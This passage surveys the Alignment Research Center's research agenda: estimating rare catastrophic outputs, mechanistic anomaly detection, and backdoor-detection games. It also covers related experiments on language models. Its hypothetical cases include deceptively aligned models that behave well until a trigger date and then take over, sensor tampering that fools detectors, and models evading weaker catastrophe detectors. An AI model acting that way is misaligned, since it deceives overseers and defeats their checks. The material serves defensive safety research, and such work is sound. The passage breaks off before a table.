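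Christiano gave a more direct answer in 2026. When Matolcsi was at ARC, the researchers expected to accept some logical facts without explanation, such as a chess network's rule that a queen is worth nine pawns. Christiano found this worrying, because one could then accept "the model tells the truth" without explanation too. ARC now aims to explain everything a network computes, so it no longer has to choose which parts deserve an explanation. A network with a trillion weights would have a single explanation of about a trillion parameters, covering all the structure the network had learned. The estimator would work out unstructured details as needed, and would capture more of them with more computing time. Christiano acknowledges that this makes the agenda look much more ambitious and moves the difficulty to its earlier steps.

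If ARC could produce such an explanation, it would include any machinery for deception, even if that machinery didn't affect performance. But the search for an explanation might miss it, because the matching sampling principle requires accuracy only on average over random contexts. If deception changes the model's behavior in one context in a billion, an explanation that omits it will be almost as accurate on average as one that includes it. Christiano acknowledges that a very specific question may need extra advice, but someone would have to know which question to ask.

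Compression might provide a better incentive because it would score how well the explanation describes the weights themselves. Machinery for deception takes up weights even when it has no effect on the loss, so leaving it out would make the description worse. But the difference could be very small. If the machinery used a million of a network's trillion weights, it would make up only about a millionth of what the explanation had to describe.

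## Estimating the probability of rare outputs

Low probability estimation means estimating how often a model gives an output too rare to appear in a feasible number of samples. It is the first of the two uses ARC plans for its estimators.

The plan starts with a catastrophe detector $C$, a program that takes a model's output and returns 1 if the output is catastrophic and 0 if it is not. The Alignment Research Center suggests building one from several copies of a strong language model, which would work together to investigate whether the output is suspicious. For a model $M$ and an input distribution $D$, the probability of a catastrophe is

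$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}[C(M(x))].$$

During training, one optimizer would change the input distribution to make this probability as high as possible, in effect searching for situations in which the model misbehaves. Another would change the model's weights to make the probability as low as possible.

With sampling, this scheme stops making progress once catastrophes become rare. If a million runs contain no catastrophe, the optimizers get no signal, whether the true probability is one in a hundred million or zero.

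ARC hopes to do better by using the structure of $C$, $M$ and $D$. In its example of three one-in-a-million conditions, the detector's code shows that an output is catastrophic only if all three conditions hold, and an analysis of the model and the input distribution shows that they are independent. This reduces the number of runs needed from about $10^{18}$ to about three million. But the estimate depends heavily on independence. If the second condition held whenever the first did, the true probability would be $10^{-12}$ instead of $10^{-18}$.

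### A trigger that testers cannot reproduce

Jacob Hilton's talk *Low probability estimation* gives an example of deceptive alignment in which a model checks every input for signs of the current year. It behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032, and then does something completely different. To catch it by ordinary testing, someone would have to write documents that convincingly appear to come from 2032. Changing the dates on old newspaper articles probably wouldn't fool an intelligent model, because other details would give them away.

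Hilton suggests filling in uncertain details, such as the name of the president, at random. A few of the resulting documents might be convincing, and nobody would need to know which ones. Suppose three neurons each detect one detail, and the bad behavior starts when all three are active. An estimator that accounted for this structure would assign the behavior a nonzero probability even without an input that activates all three, and training could then remove the behavior.

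A more extreme case is a model that misbehaves only when a cryptographic hash of its input equals a particular string. A hash function scrambles its input into a string of fixed length, and nobody knows a feasible way to find an input that gives a chosen string. But it is easy to estimate how often the model misbehaves by treating the hash as random.

An audience member asked Hilton why a probability on one distribution should be informative about another. He replied that adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that make a model fail and then train on them, has the same difficulty. Somebody still has to think of situations in which the trigger is possible. Describing a broad range of situations is easier than constructing one convincing input, but developers could still choose a range that excludes the trigger.

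The estimate is also a poor forecast of what would happen after deployment. If made-up documents get each of three random details right one time in a thousand, the trigger appears in one in a billion of them. But in 2032, nearly every genuine newspaper would get all three right. The estimate is therefore more useful for identifying what training should remove than for deciding whether a model is safe to release.

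### Four methods on small language models

Gabriel Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested several methods on transformers with one, two and four layers. (A different Wu, Wilson Wu, co-wrote the later paper on random networks.) The models were trained on web text and code. They read a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and give each of 48,262 possible next tokens a score called a logit. The token with the highest logit is the output.

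The researchers used the model outputting one particular token as a stand-in for a catastrophe. They defined eight input distributions by formula, with the token at each position chosen independently of the others. One produces random hexadecimal characters, another English words in no meaningful order, and a third random Python code that always ends in a colon.

To find the true probabilities, they ran each model on $2^{32}$ (about 4.3 billion) inputs from each distribution. They then selected up to 256 target tokens per distribution, with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each method was limited to roughly $2^{16}$ (65,536) runs, so plain sampling would usually not produce a given target even once.

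Two of the methods use importance sampling to see the target more often. Suppose a model outputs the target only when the input contains a certain word, which happens one time in a million. If we draw inputs that contain the word half of the time, half of our runs will be hits. We then count each hit as

$$\frac{10^{-6}}{0.5} = 2 \times 10^{-6},$$

and the average over all runs comes out at one in a million, as it should.

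Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) looks for a better distribution one position at a time:

1. Draw 256 inputs from the current distribution.
2. Use gradients to estimate how much each possible token, at each position, would raise the target's logit.
3. Make the helpful tokens more likely and the unhelpful ones less likely.
4. Repeat this 256 times, and average the corrected counts of hits.

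This method treats the positions as independent, so it can miss a target that depends on a combination, such as the last two tokens being the same. Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) can find combinations because it works with whole inputs:

1. Start from a random input.
2. Pick a position, and use the gradient there to propose a replacement token.
3. Accept or reject the proposal by a rule that makes the walk spend more time on inputs with a high target logit.
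4. Discard the first third of the walk, and average the corrected counts of hits over the rest.

The other two methods are what the paper calls activation extrapolation. They run the model on ordinary random inputs and estimate how likely a target is from outputs that fall short of it. Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) uses the presumption of independence:

1. Run the model on 65,536 random inputs and record the 512 activations just before the logits.
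2. Rescale the activations so that they are uncorrelated and have the same variance.
3. Find the smallest change from the average activations that would make the model output the target.
4. Split each recorded set of activations into a part $a$ in that direction and a remainder $b$.
5. Combine every $a$ with every $b$, and report the fraction of combinations that would produce the target.

This turns 65,536 samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. For any given $b$, the values of $a$ that work form a single interval, so the method can sort the values of $a$ once and look up how many fall in each interval, instead of checking every artificial sample.

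If $a$ and $b$ are independent and matter equally, QLD needs about $1/\sqrt{p}$ samples for a target with probability $p$. For a one-in-100-million target, that is 10,000 samples instead of 100 million. If only $a$ matters, combining it with different values of $b$ adds nothing, and QLD does no better than sampling.

The last method, Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD), is a simple baseline. It records how far the target's logit falls below the highest one, fits a Gaussian to these gaps, and calculates how often the gap should reach zero.

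### Scores and ranking

Ordinary squared error would be a bad way to score these estimates, because guessing zero for a one-in-a-billion event gives a tiny error. Wu and Hilton used the Itakura–Saito loss. For a true probability $p$ and an estimate $q$, it is

$$\frac{p}{q} - \ln\frac{p}{q} - 1,$$

which depends only on the ratio of the two. A perfect estimate scores 0. An estimate ten times too high scores 1.40 and one ten times too low scores 6.70, so the loss penalizes underestimating a risk more heavily.

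Many of the estimates were 0, which makes the loss infinite, so the researchers adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. They held out one token at a time to check that the fit generalized. The scores below are averages over the eight distributions after this adjustment. The constant is the best single guess for all the targets, which is effectively what plain sampling gives at this budget.

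| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| GLD | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| ITGIS | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| MHIS | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Both importance-sampling methods beat QLD on average at every model size. QLD came first in only one of the 24 combinations of model and distribution, Spanish text on the one-layer model. None of the methods was very accurate. The best score for the four-layer model, 1.48, is about the score a method would get by overestimating every probability by a factor of 11.

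This was a negative result for ARC, because the method based on its ideas did worse than searching for inputs. When the researchers gave QLD many more samples, it improved for a while and then leveled off, still behind the importance-sampling methods. They concluded that $a$ and $b$ were not independent enough. QLD does save compute when there are many targets, because it can reuse the same 65,536 runs for all of them, while importance sampling needs new runs for each one.

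The result is a weak test of mechanistic estimation, however, because all four methods run the model on inputs. ITGIS and MHIS, which performed best, also have to find inputs that produce the target. QLD doesn't, but it estimates from samples how $a$ and $b$ vary, which ARC's rule against generalizing from observed behavior forbids. QLD also analyzes only the model's last layer. Hilton said in his talk that the methods ARC hopes for would make much more use of the intermediate layers.

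Wu and Hilton remained interested in activation extrapolation because training a model to lower its estimates might work where adversarial training fails. Lowering an importance-sampling estimate is essentially adversarial training, since it means finding bad inputs and training on them, and it fails when nobody can find those inputs. Lowering an estimate from QLD, an activation extrapolation method, doesn't correspond to any known search. Wu and Hilton did not train a model this way.

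### How the ranking depends on the scoring

The adjustment formula is a weakness of the experiment because it requires the true probabilities, which developers would not have in practice, and replaces estimates of zero with more reasonable values. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) repeated the comparison without the formula, using the same models and distributions.

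They scored each estimate with

$$\int_p^q \frac{t - p}{(t + \varepsilon)^{\alpha}}\, dt,$$

where $p$ is again the true probability and $q$ the estimate. The small number $\varepsilon$ keeps the penalty finite when the estimate is zero. The number $\alpha$ controls how unequally the score treats the two kinds of error. At $\alpha = 1.5$, being ten times too high costs about as much as being ten times too low. At $\alpha = 2$, with $\varepsilon$ set to zero, the formula gives the Itakura–Saito loss.

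Without the adjustment, ITGIS and MHIS often returned zero for the rarest targets, because they never found an input that produced the target. QLD avoided this, but its estimates were too high, especially for the rarest targets.

Parulekar and Liu also introduced a new method, which divides a rare event into a series of more common ones. It starts with a large set of activations and keeps those that bring the target closest to being the model's output. It then makes many slightly altered copies of these and again keeps the closest. If one in ten passes each stage, the probability after nine stages is $10^{-9}$, although no stage involves finding anything rarer than one in ten. The altered copies must resemble activations the model really produces, so the method first fits a probability distribution to a sample of real activations.

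With roughly equal penalties for overestimates and underestimates, the new method beat all the earlier ones on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with QLD on the two-layer model. With heavy penalties for underestimates, QLD did better than the new method because QLD tends to overestimate. Someone checking for catastrophes might therefore prefer QLD, unless they were worried about false alarms.

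So the ranking that Wu and Hilton reported is less secure than it seemed. Searching for inputs did best when a formula fitted to the right answers could correct for failed searches. Without that correction, methods that work on activations look better. That is mildly encouraging for ARC, but the new method still depends on samples and uses only the final layer. Its fitted distribution also treats the rescaled activations as independent of one another, and Parulekar and Liu traced some of the method's worst underestimates to errors in that distribution.

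The true probabilities are also known only approximately. A one-in-a-billion token should appear only about four times in 4.3 billion runs, so its measured frequency could easily be off by half. Parulekar and Liu found that this noise was small compared with the methods' errors, except for the rarest targets.

### Rare outputs of random networks

ARC has a much better result for networks with random weights, using a method that never runs the network. Wu and colleagues tested this method, cumulant propagation, on networks of width 256 with four hidden layers. They replaced the last activation function with a threshold that returns 1 if a neuron's value is above 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output is the probability of an unusually high value.

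The experiment used the version that tracks cumulants up to the third order, which took about as many operations as running the network on $N$ = 5,695 random inputs. An event with a probability below $1/N$, about one in 5,700, will probably not appear in that many samples. For such an event, guessing zero gives a smaller typical error than sampling does.

Cumulant propagation had a relative error of under 30 percent for probabilities of about one in 570,000, which is 100 times lower than $1/N$. The relative error of sampling is roughly $1/\sqrt{Np}$, or 1,000 percent at that probability. Reducing it to 30 percent would take about 6.3 million samples, more than 1,000 times $N$. Cumulant propagation continued to outperform the other baselines until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times lower than $1/N$.

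This accuracy is impressive because small errors in modeling a distribution cause large relative errors in its tail probabilities. A Gaussian variable exceeds its mean by more than 4.75 standard deviations about once in a million times. If the standard deviation were 5 percent larger, the variable would exceed the same threshold about three times as often.

But the method deals with an easy kind of rare event. In a wide random network, a neuron's value is nearly Gaussian, and a few cumulants describe its deviation from a Gaussian well. High values are rare because they require many small contributions to point the same way by chance, and no special mechanism produces them.

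On trained language models, however, GLD, which extends a fitted Gaussian into the tail, was barely better than a constant guess. Hilton recalled in his talk that a Gaussian that fitted the bulk of the logits didn't fit the tails. When Parulekar and Liu tuned their method, they similarly found that replacing their heavy-tailed distribution with a Gaussian typically made the error about five times larger.

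A hidden trigger would be harder still. The model with the 2032 trigger might have ordinary activations on every other input, so the shape of their distribution would not reveal the trigger. An estimator would need an explanation that included the trigger to estimate how often it occurs, whereas the random-network experiment needed no explanation.

Wu and colleagues nevertheless think that this kind of estimate could change how trained models generalize. If a dangerous event is so rare that ordinary training never samples it, nothing in the training data discourages it, and the model may not avoid it. A developer who trained on a mechanistic estimate could lower the event's probability without seeing it happen. The distillation experiment by Wu and colleagues, described earlier, trained on a mechanistic estimate but didn't involve rare events.

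### Forecasting from samples on larger models

Other researchers estimate rare behavior in much larger models by extrapolating from samples. A language model can answer the same query in different ways, so *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) assigns each query an elicitation probability, which is the probability that the query produces the unwanted behavior. This probability can be above zero even for a query that the model refuses nearly every time, and the queries with the highest elicitation probabilities account for much of the risk.

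The method measures the elicitation probabilities of a set of test queries and uses the ten highest to predict the highest probability in a much larger set. It relies on a regularity from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record values. If we write the highest elicitation probability as a power of ten, the size of the exponent should shrink by about the same ratio each time the number of queries grows tenfold.

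For example, suppose that the worst query in a hundred has an elicitation probability of $10^{-6}$, and the worst in a thousand has a probability of $10^{-4}$. The exponent has shrunk by a third. If it shrinks by a third again with each further tenfold increase in the number of queries, we would expect about $10^{-2.67}$ for the worst query in ten thousand and $10^{-1.78}$, or 1.7 percent, for the worst in a hundred thousand.

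Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models, with queries meant to obtain instructions for making dangerous substances. In most of the tests, they calculated the probability of one specific harmful text. This takes a single run, because the model assigns a probability to every token. From test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the probability for the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time, and too low 34 percent of the time. Forecasts from a simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the queries, were too low 72 percent of the time.

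*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (April 2026) deals with one query at a time. It uses importance sampling, drawing answers from a version of the model whose activations have been steered toward harmful answers. The corrections for this steering are easy to calculate because both versions of the model assign a probability to any answer. Parulekar and Liu report that the method needs far fewer samples than plain Monte Carlo.

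These methods apply to full answers from models that people use, whereas ARC's experiments covered single tokens from very small models. For a developer who wants to know how often ordinary users will get a harmful answer, these methods are more useful than anything ARC has produced.

Jones and colleagues also assume that queries after deployment come from the same distribution as the test queries, an assumption ARC wants to avoid. If a model has a behavior triggered by the year 2032, its elicitation probabilities could be close to zero on every test query, and the ten highest probabilities would show no sign of the trigger. Steering changes the model directly, so it might reveal such behavior, but only if it happens to produce the right kind of answer. Estimating the risk of a query is also of limited help if nobody has thought of the query.

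### Inputs that have no formula

No one can write down the distribution of a chatbot's inputs, so Wu and Hilton suggest using a second model to generate inputs. For deceptive alignment, they propose a distribution broad enough to give every possible real input some probability, however small.

The Alignment Research Center's more general plan is to learn the input distribution from samples and analyze only the model mechanistically. A simple example shows how this could beat sampling. Suppose each input is a number drawn from a Gaussian distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and an unknown mean. The model fails on any input above a threshold that happens to lie 3 standard deviations above the mean, so the true failure probability is 0.00135.

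With 1,000 sample inputs, we could run the model on each and count the failures. We would expect one or two, and the estimate would typically be off by 0.0012, almost as much as the probability itself. We could instead use the samples only to estimate the mean, then calculate how much of the resulting Gaussian lies above the threshold. The typical error would then be about 0.00014, roughly an eighth as large.

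As the number of samples grows, both errors shrink at the same rate, so the second method keeps its advantage. But the second method works only if the inputs are Gaussian. If extreme inputs are more common than they would be under a Gaussian, its estimate will be too low no matter how many samples we have.

This is a serious problem for rare failures, because the inputs that cause them may themselves be rare, and samples give the least information about rare inputs. ARC would address it with a prior, an assumption about the general form of the distribution. One suggestion is to assume that the inputs come from a generative model, a neural network that turns random numbers into realistic data, and to infer its weights from the samples.

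ARC trusts samples of the world because nothing has tuned the world to look safe. This is a good reason for homework questions but a weaker one for jailbreaks, which people write specifically to make models fail. Using a generative model in place of the world raises another problem. A model good enough to produce realistic conversations would be another large trained network, and developers would be judging it by its behavior on samples. ARC would have to explain why that is acceptable for the generative model but not for the model under test.

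ARC says it has spent very little time on real data. It previously didn't know how to begin, but now sees the subject as a series of well-defined technical questions that it hasn't yet worked on.

### Regularities that come from the world

The model's weights also contain information about the world. Matolcsi argued that any explanation of a realistic network must include empirical regularities, facts that the network learned from data and nobody could deduce from logic or mathematics. The explanation has to assume these facts without giving a reason for them, which brings back the worry that it might assume the model's good behavior in the same way.

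Low probability estimation looked like it might avoid this problem. If the input distribution and the catastrophe are both formally defined, the probability of catastrophe is a purely mathematical quantity, and perhaps it could be explained without reference to the world.

After discussing the matter with others, Hilton conceded to Matolcsi that ARC could not avoid the question of empirical regularities in any realistic application, if only because realistic models learn from empirical data. The only exception they could think of was the formal version of low probability estimation, which they didn't find especially compelling. It was unclear whether one could explain even a purely formal event without empirical regularities, and restricting the work to formal distributions and events would make the results less useful.

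The example of 2032 shows how an estimate could depend on facts about the world. The model's three neurons check details such as the date and the president's name. Estimating how often all three are active on real documents requires information about which names go with which dates. The network may have learned this from its training data, but it can't be derived from mathematics alone. An estimator that treated the details as independent could greatly underestimate the probability, as in the example of the three conditions.

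Hilton still thought it would be easier to work out what a heuristic explanation is before dealing with empirical regularities, since the second problem would then be more concrete. But he had moved towards Matolcsi's view, and said it seemed worth working on both in parallel to some extent.

### Detectors that a smarter model can fool

Even an exact value of $\mathbb{E}[C(M(x))]$ is only as useful as the detector $C$. Wu and Hilton show how a vague property such as "the model writes buggy code" could be defined formally, by asking GPT-4 whether the code contains any bugs and counting the cases in which its answer ends with "YES". This definition is precise, but it measures how often GPT-4 reports bugs, which may differ from how often the code contains them.

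The detector can miss a catastrophe or flag something that isn't one. On a very broad input distribution, a model might occasionally do something that looks catastrophic by accident. Wu and Hilton say the definition of a catastrophe would have to be strict enough to exclude these accidents, or the estimate would lead to false alarms.

Missed catastrophes are the greater danger. ARC considers them one of the two hardest problems with its scheme, because a model smarter than the detector could make a catastrophic output look harmless. Suppose that ten in every billion of a model's outputs are catastrophic and the detector recognizes nine of them. Training could eliminate those nine and bring the estimate down to zero while the tenth remained. It could also teach the model to cause the same harm in ways the detector misses, because this lowers the estimate as much as behaving safely does.

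A better estimator can't fix this, because it would still estimate the wrong quantity. To address the problem, ARC proposes mechanistic anomaly detection, which would flag an output that the detector classifies as harmless for an unusual reason.

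## Detecting outputs produced by an abnormal mechanism

Suppose a model predicts what the cameras in a vault will show over the next hour, and we use its predictions to choose a plan for protecting a diamond. The model may predict footage of an undisturbed diamond because the diamond will still be there, or because someone will have tampered with the cameras. A catastrophe detector that examines only the footage can't distinguish these cases, even if we can accurately estimate how often it raises an alarm. Mechanistic anomaly detection, the second use ARC plans for its explanations, would examine the model's internal computation to find the reason for the prediction.

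### Checking the reason for a prediction

The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022), which describes joint work by Christiano and Mark Xu, sets out the proposal:

1. Collect trusted inputs, meaning situations in which the model predicts an undisturbed diamond and we are confident that the diamond really does stay in place.
2. Find an explanation π of why the model so often makes this prediction, based on its weights and the input distribution.
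3. When the model makes the same prediction on a new input, test whether π accounts for it.
4. If it doesn't, flag the prediction as an anomaly.

In footage of an undisturbed diamond, millions of pixels hardly change from one frame to the next, and several cameras agree from different angles. Such a specific pattern wouldn't happen by chance, so ARC expects it to have an explanation. In a model that simulates physics in detail, the explanation might be that the diamond is a stable arrangement of atoms and that light reflected from it reaches the cameras. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the footage looks the same, but the explanation no longer applies because the arrangement of atoms was not stable. The explanation also fails if someone feeds the cameras a recording, because light from the vault then has no effect on the picture.

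This method flags inputs that the model handles in an unusual way, even if they look ordinary, and it can pass strange inputs that the model handles normally. Ordinary anomaly detection flags inputs that are themselves unusual.

The proposal grew out of eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of extracting a model's internal picture of the world. We could try to train the model to answer the question "Is the diamond still there?", but it might learn to give the answer that a person watching the cameras would believe. Mechanistic anomaly detection doesn't need an honest answer from the model. If the predicted footage arises for the normal reason, we conclude that the model predicts the diamond will be there. This method doesn't require translating the model's internal picture into words, but it does require finding the explanation π first.

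### Rare but harmless mechanisms

A real model probably has many mechanisms that lead it to predict an undisturbed diamond, and nobody can say in advance which are good. ARC assumes only that the bad ones, such as tampering, account for less than a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of the trusted cases. A set of mechanisms is "plausibly good" if it accounts for at least $1-\varepsilon$ of those cases. The test flags a new prediction if any plausibly good set fails to account for it.

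For example, suppose the explanation divides 100,000 trusted cases as follows, including ten cases of tampering that slipped through:

| Why the diamond looks safe | Cases | Flagged at ε = 0.1%? | Flagged at ε = 0.02%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody tries to steal it | 95,000 | No | No |
| A lock stops the robber | 4,940 | No | No |
| A dog scares the robber away | 50 | Yes | No |
| Someone tampers with the cameras | 10 | Yes | Yes |

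At ε = 0.1 percent, a plausibly good set can leave out up to 100 cases. It can therefore leave out tampering, so the test flags any prediction that depends on tampering. The lock accounts for 4,940 cases, too many to leave out. But the set can also leave out the dog, so the test raises a false alarm when a prediction depends on the dog. Lowering ε to 0.02 percent fixes this, but only because tampering is rarer than every good mechanism and we know roughly how rare it is.

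The Alignment Research Center (ARC) describes an extreme case in which ε is one in a billion and the model has a billion equally common reasons for expecting objects to stay where they are. The test can't distinguish any of these reasons from tampering, so it raises false alarms, which ARC considers mild and manageable. One could lower ε further, or ask the AI for plans that keep the diamond safe for roughly the usual mix of reasons.

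The test also depends on what counts as a mechanism. If a set could include or exclude any individual case, some set would always leave out exactly the new input, and the test would flag every new input.

In a 2023 interview with the AI safety podcaster Daniel Filan, Xu described a simpler rule for a world that doesn't change. Developers list every mechanism that occurs on a million trusted inputs, flag any other mechanism, and add it to the list if it turns out to be harmless. He estimated that false alarms would then occur on about one input in a million.

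That estimate holds for a single rare mechanism, but not if there are many. If a model had a million harmless mechanisms, each used on one input in a million, a sample of a million inputs would miss about 37 percent of them, and the rule would flag about 37 percent of new inputs. Xu answers that mechanisms are general. A model that has learned to add will use the same procedure on larger numbers than it has seen. The rule therefore works only if a model handles most new inputs with fairly few general mechanisms.

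### Two good reasons for the same footage

Suppose that nobody tried to rob the vault in any of the trusted cases. Then a robber appears, and the AI proposes a clever defense that would work. The diamond would be safe because of this defense, but the explanation covers neither the defense nor tampering, so the test might flag both. A developer could accept this and have people review every new situation. But an AI that can protect the diamond only in familiar ways is much less useful against a new threat.

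Xu told Filan that the diamond should appear on camera "for the normal reason" but be there "for any reason". To separate these two requirements, ARC suggests adding a second sensor, a pressure plate under the diamond. Suppose the diamond is present in half the trusted cases, so each sensor detects it half the time. If the sensors were unrelated, both would detect it a quarter of the time, but both actually detect it half the time because the diamond sets off both. Any plausibly good set of mechanisms has to include this common cause.

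The revised test looks for a plausibly good set that accounts for each sensor's reading on the new input, but not for the two readings occurring together. If it finds one, it flags the input:

- If the AI defends the diamond, any set that accounts for the camera reading must include the fact that the defense kept the diamond in place. The diamond's effect on both sensors then accounts for the joint reading, so the defense passes.
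- If someone tampers with both sensors, one mechanism accounts for the camera and another for the plate. The two almost never occurred together in the trusted cases, so a plausibly good set can leave out their combination. The test flags the tampering.

Xu illustrated this with five levers that cost a dollar each to pull. The first three together build a wall that stops the robber. The fourth makes one sensor report a diamond, and the fifth does the same for the other sensor. A search for the cheapest plan that makes both sensors report a diamond would select pulling the last two levers, and the revised test should reject that plan.

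Filan objected that tampering has a common cause too, because the AI wants both sensors to report a diamond. Xu replied that an explanation has to describe how the AI's action affects each sensor, not only what the AI wanted, though he said he found this area confusing. Fakes pose a similar difficulty, because a single fake with the right look and weight would set off both sensors in the same way as the diamond, and the test as described would probably let it pass. More sensors might help if some responded to properties that a fake lacks. The Alignment Research Center had mostly set the two-sensor idea aside in 2022, because whether it works depends on what form explanations take.

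### An explanation that covers too much

An explanation can also be so broad that it covers the bad mechanism. Filan asked about an AI that checks the date every day and plans to behave well until day 50, then take over. If developers trained the AI only up to day 40, the explanation "it checks the date and follows its plan" covers everything it did in training and also the takeover on day 50.

Xu answers that this description doesn't explain why the AI behaved well in training. A full explanation has to include that the date was always before day 50. On day 50 that is no longer true, so the explanation fails and the test raises an alarm, even if nobody knows what the AI is about to do.

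But many other things are constant in training. If all the training data came from before 2024, the same rule would raise an alarm on the first day of 2024. To avoid this, we could describe the model's reasoning more generally. Xu hoped, for example, that an AI journalist covering an unexpected coup would still count as using its normal methods. Filan pointed out that someone learning a new board game is also reasoning as usual, but only if we describe their reasoning very generally. Under such a general description, an AI that has always been waiting for a chance to take over is reasoning as usual when it takes the chance.

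ARC hopes to find explanations with a level of detail between these extremes. On trusted inputs, a deceptive model's predictions vary with its beliefs about the vault, while its decision to report them honestly stays fixed. When it deceives its developers, its predictions depend on what it is trying to make them believe. An explanation that includes the decision to report honestly could distinguish the two cases. But no one has given a rule for choosing the right amount of detail, and, as Matolcsi argued, the search for explanations might miss that decision.

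### The backdoor game

A model with a backdoor behaves normally except on inputs that contain a secret trigger. ARC suggested backdoors as a test case because such a model clearly has two different mechanisms, and it is easy to check whether a method has caught the trigger. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, turned a version of the problem into a game about functions that return 0 or 1:

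1. An attacker chooses an input distribution $D$ and an original function $f$ from some class of functions.
2. A trigger $x^*$ is a random draw from $D$.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ from the same class. It must differ from $f$ on the trigger, but on no more than a fraction ε of inputs overall.
4. A coin flip decides whether the defender receives $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger. The defender has to work out which.

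The defender can read the full description of the function and run the function on random inputs. In the analogy with deceptive alignment, $f$ is an honest model, $f^*$ is a deceptive one, and the trigger is an input on which the deceptive model misbehaves. The defender has to judge one particular input because Goldwasser and colleagues showed in 2022 that a backdoor can be undetectable in practice when the defender has no such input to examine.

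The trigger has to be random because otherwise the attacker could choose two functions that almost always agree, and then pick an input on which they differ. The defender could only guess which function was the original.

| Result | Functions | Assumptions | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem 4.1 | Any class | Unlimited computing time | The defender almost always wins if ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the class's VC dimension |
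| Corollary 5.2 | Any class that an algorithm can learn efficiently | ε is small enough | The defender wins in polynomial time |
| Theorem 5.3 | A specially constructed class | Programs can consult a shared random function | The defender wins in polynomial time, although no efficient algorithm can learn the class |
| Theorem 5.5 | Boolean circuits of polynomial size | One-way functions and efficient indistinguishability obfuscation exist | A polynomial-time defender does barely better than a coin flip |
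| Theorem 6.1 | Decision trees with polynomially many leaves | Every input is equally likely, and ε is small enough | The defender wins in about the time it takes to run the tree once |

The VC dimension measures how flexible a class of functions is. It is the size of the largest set of inputs on which the class can produce every possible pattern of 0s and 1s. For neural networks, it is similar to the number of weights. Theorem 4.1 says that the defender's best possible chance of winning is

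$$\max\left(\tfrac{1}{2},\ 1 - \Theta(\text{VC} \times \varepsilon)\right),$$

where $\Theta$ hides a constant factor. If the VC dimension is a million and the backdoor affects one input in a billion, the defender loses about one game in a thousand, up to that constant.

To win, the defender trains several new functions on samples from the one it received and takes a majority vote among them. Small random samples will probably miss the few inputs the attacker changed, so the vote on the given input should match what the original function would have returned. If the function it received returns something else, the defender concludes that the input is the trigger. The exact method takes exponential time, but a fast learning algorithm can replace it when one exists, which gives Corollary 5.2.

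Theorem 5.5 is the most worrying result for ARC because boolean circuits can express essentially anything that neural networks can. It holds even when $f$ and $f^*$ differ on only one input. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most cryptographers believe both of the theorem's assumptions are true.

Theorem 6.1 comes closest to what ARC wants. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to an input's bits until it reaches a leaf that contains the answer. The defender counts the tests the tree applied to the given input and raises an alarm if there were too many.

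Suppose each tree has at most 1,000 leaves. A leaf that is 20 questions deep receives about one input in a million, so all the leaves at least that deep receive at most about one input in 1,000. The original tree therefore rarely uses 20 questions on a random input. Suppose also that both trees used fewer than 20 questions on the trigger. Their outputs would then differ on every input with the same answers to those questions as the trigger, and there would be too many such inputs if ε is below $2^{-40}$. So at least one tree must use 20 or more questions on the trigger, and it is almost certainly the backdoored one.

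Christiano and colleagues call this defense mechanistic because it examines how the tree computed the answer without running the tree on other inputs. They had few other examples of such defenses. For boolean formulas, looking for a gate that receives an unusual combination of inputs can fail. Thomas Read found a backdoored formula in which every gate receives each possible combination on at least an eighth of random inputs to the formula, so the trigger looks normal at each gate. Rewriting the formula in a different form before checking the gates might help.

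The favorable theorems probably don't carry over to deceptive alignment. The Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* explains that a deceptive model misbehaves on inputs that its own reasoning picks out, whereas the game requires it to misbehave on a random input. Training new copies and taking a vote may not help either, because the same kind of training produced the deception.

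The impossibility result may not apply in practice either, since ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a precisely hidden backdoor. ARC again proposes to handle obfuscation by watching training. In the construction behind Theorem 5.5, a defender who had the attacker's secret key could easily find the trigger, and a record of training might be similarly useful. ARC has suggested a version of the game in which the defender can see how the attacker produced the function, but the 2024 paper has no theorem for that case.

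### Detectors that look for unusual activations

Other researchers have tested simpler detectors on trained language models. EleutherAI's *mad research update* describes work from December 2023 in which the group fine-tuned models to answer questions in two ways. The models answered as accurately as they could if the prompt began with "Alice:", and used an unreliable rule that sometimes gave the right answer if it began with "Bob:". The detectors had to tell from a model's internals which way it was answering, without labeled examples of the Bob case, and the first results were strong.

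Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, suspected that the detectors were just recognizing the name Alice, so they made the test harder by using 16 names for each kind of behavior. They trained the detectors on easy questions with four of the Alice-like names and tested them on hard questions with other names. With one standard detector on one of the models, the additional names left detection unchanged or made it worse, often much worse, on every task except modular addition. Some of the earlier success therefore probably came from recognizing the name.

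The researchers fine-tuned two models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. A typical detector measured how far a new input's activations were from the average for trusted inputs, relative to how much activations normally vary. The researchers scored detectors by AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random Bob-like input as more anomalous than a random Alice-like one. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect detector scores 1.

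Among detectors that used only trusted inputs, the best average score was 0.85 for Mistral and 0.76 for Llama. Detectors that could also learn from unlabeled test inputs reached 0.94 and 0.79. But these averages hide large differences between tasks. The table gives the average over all detectors:

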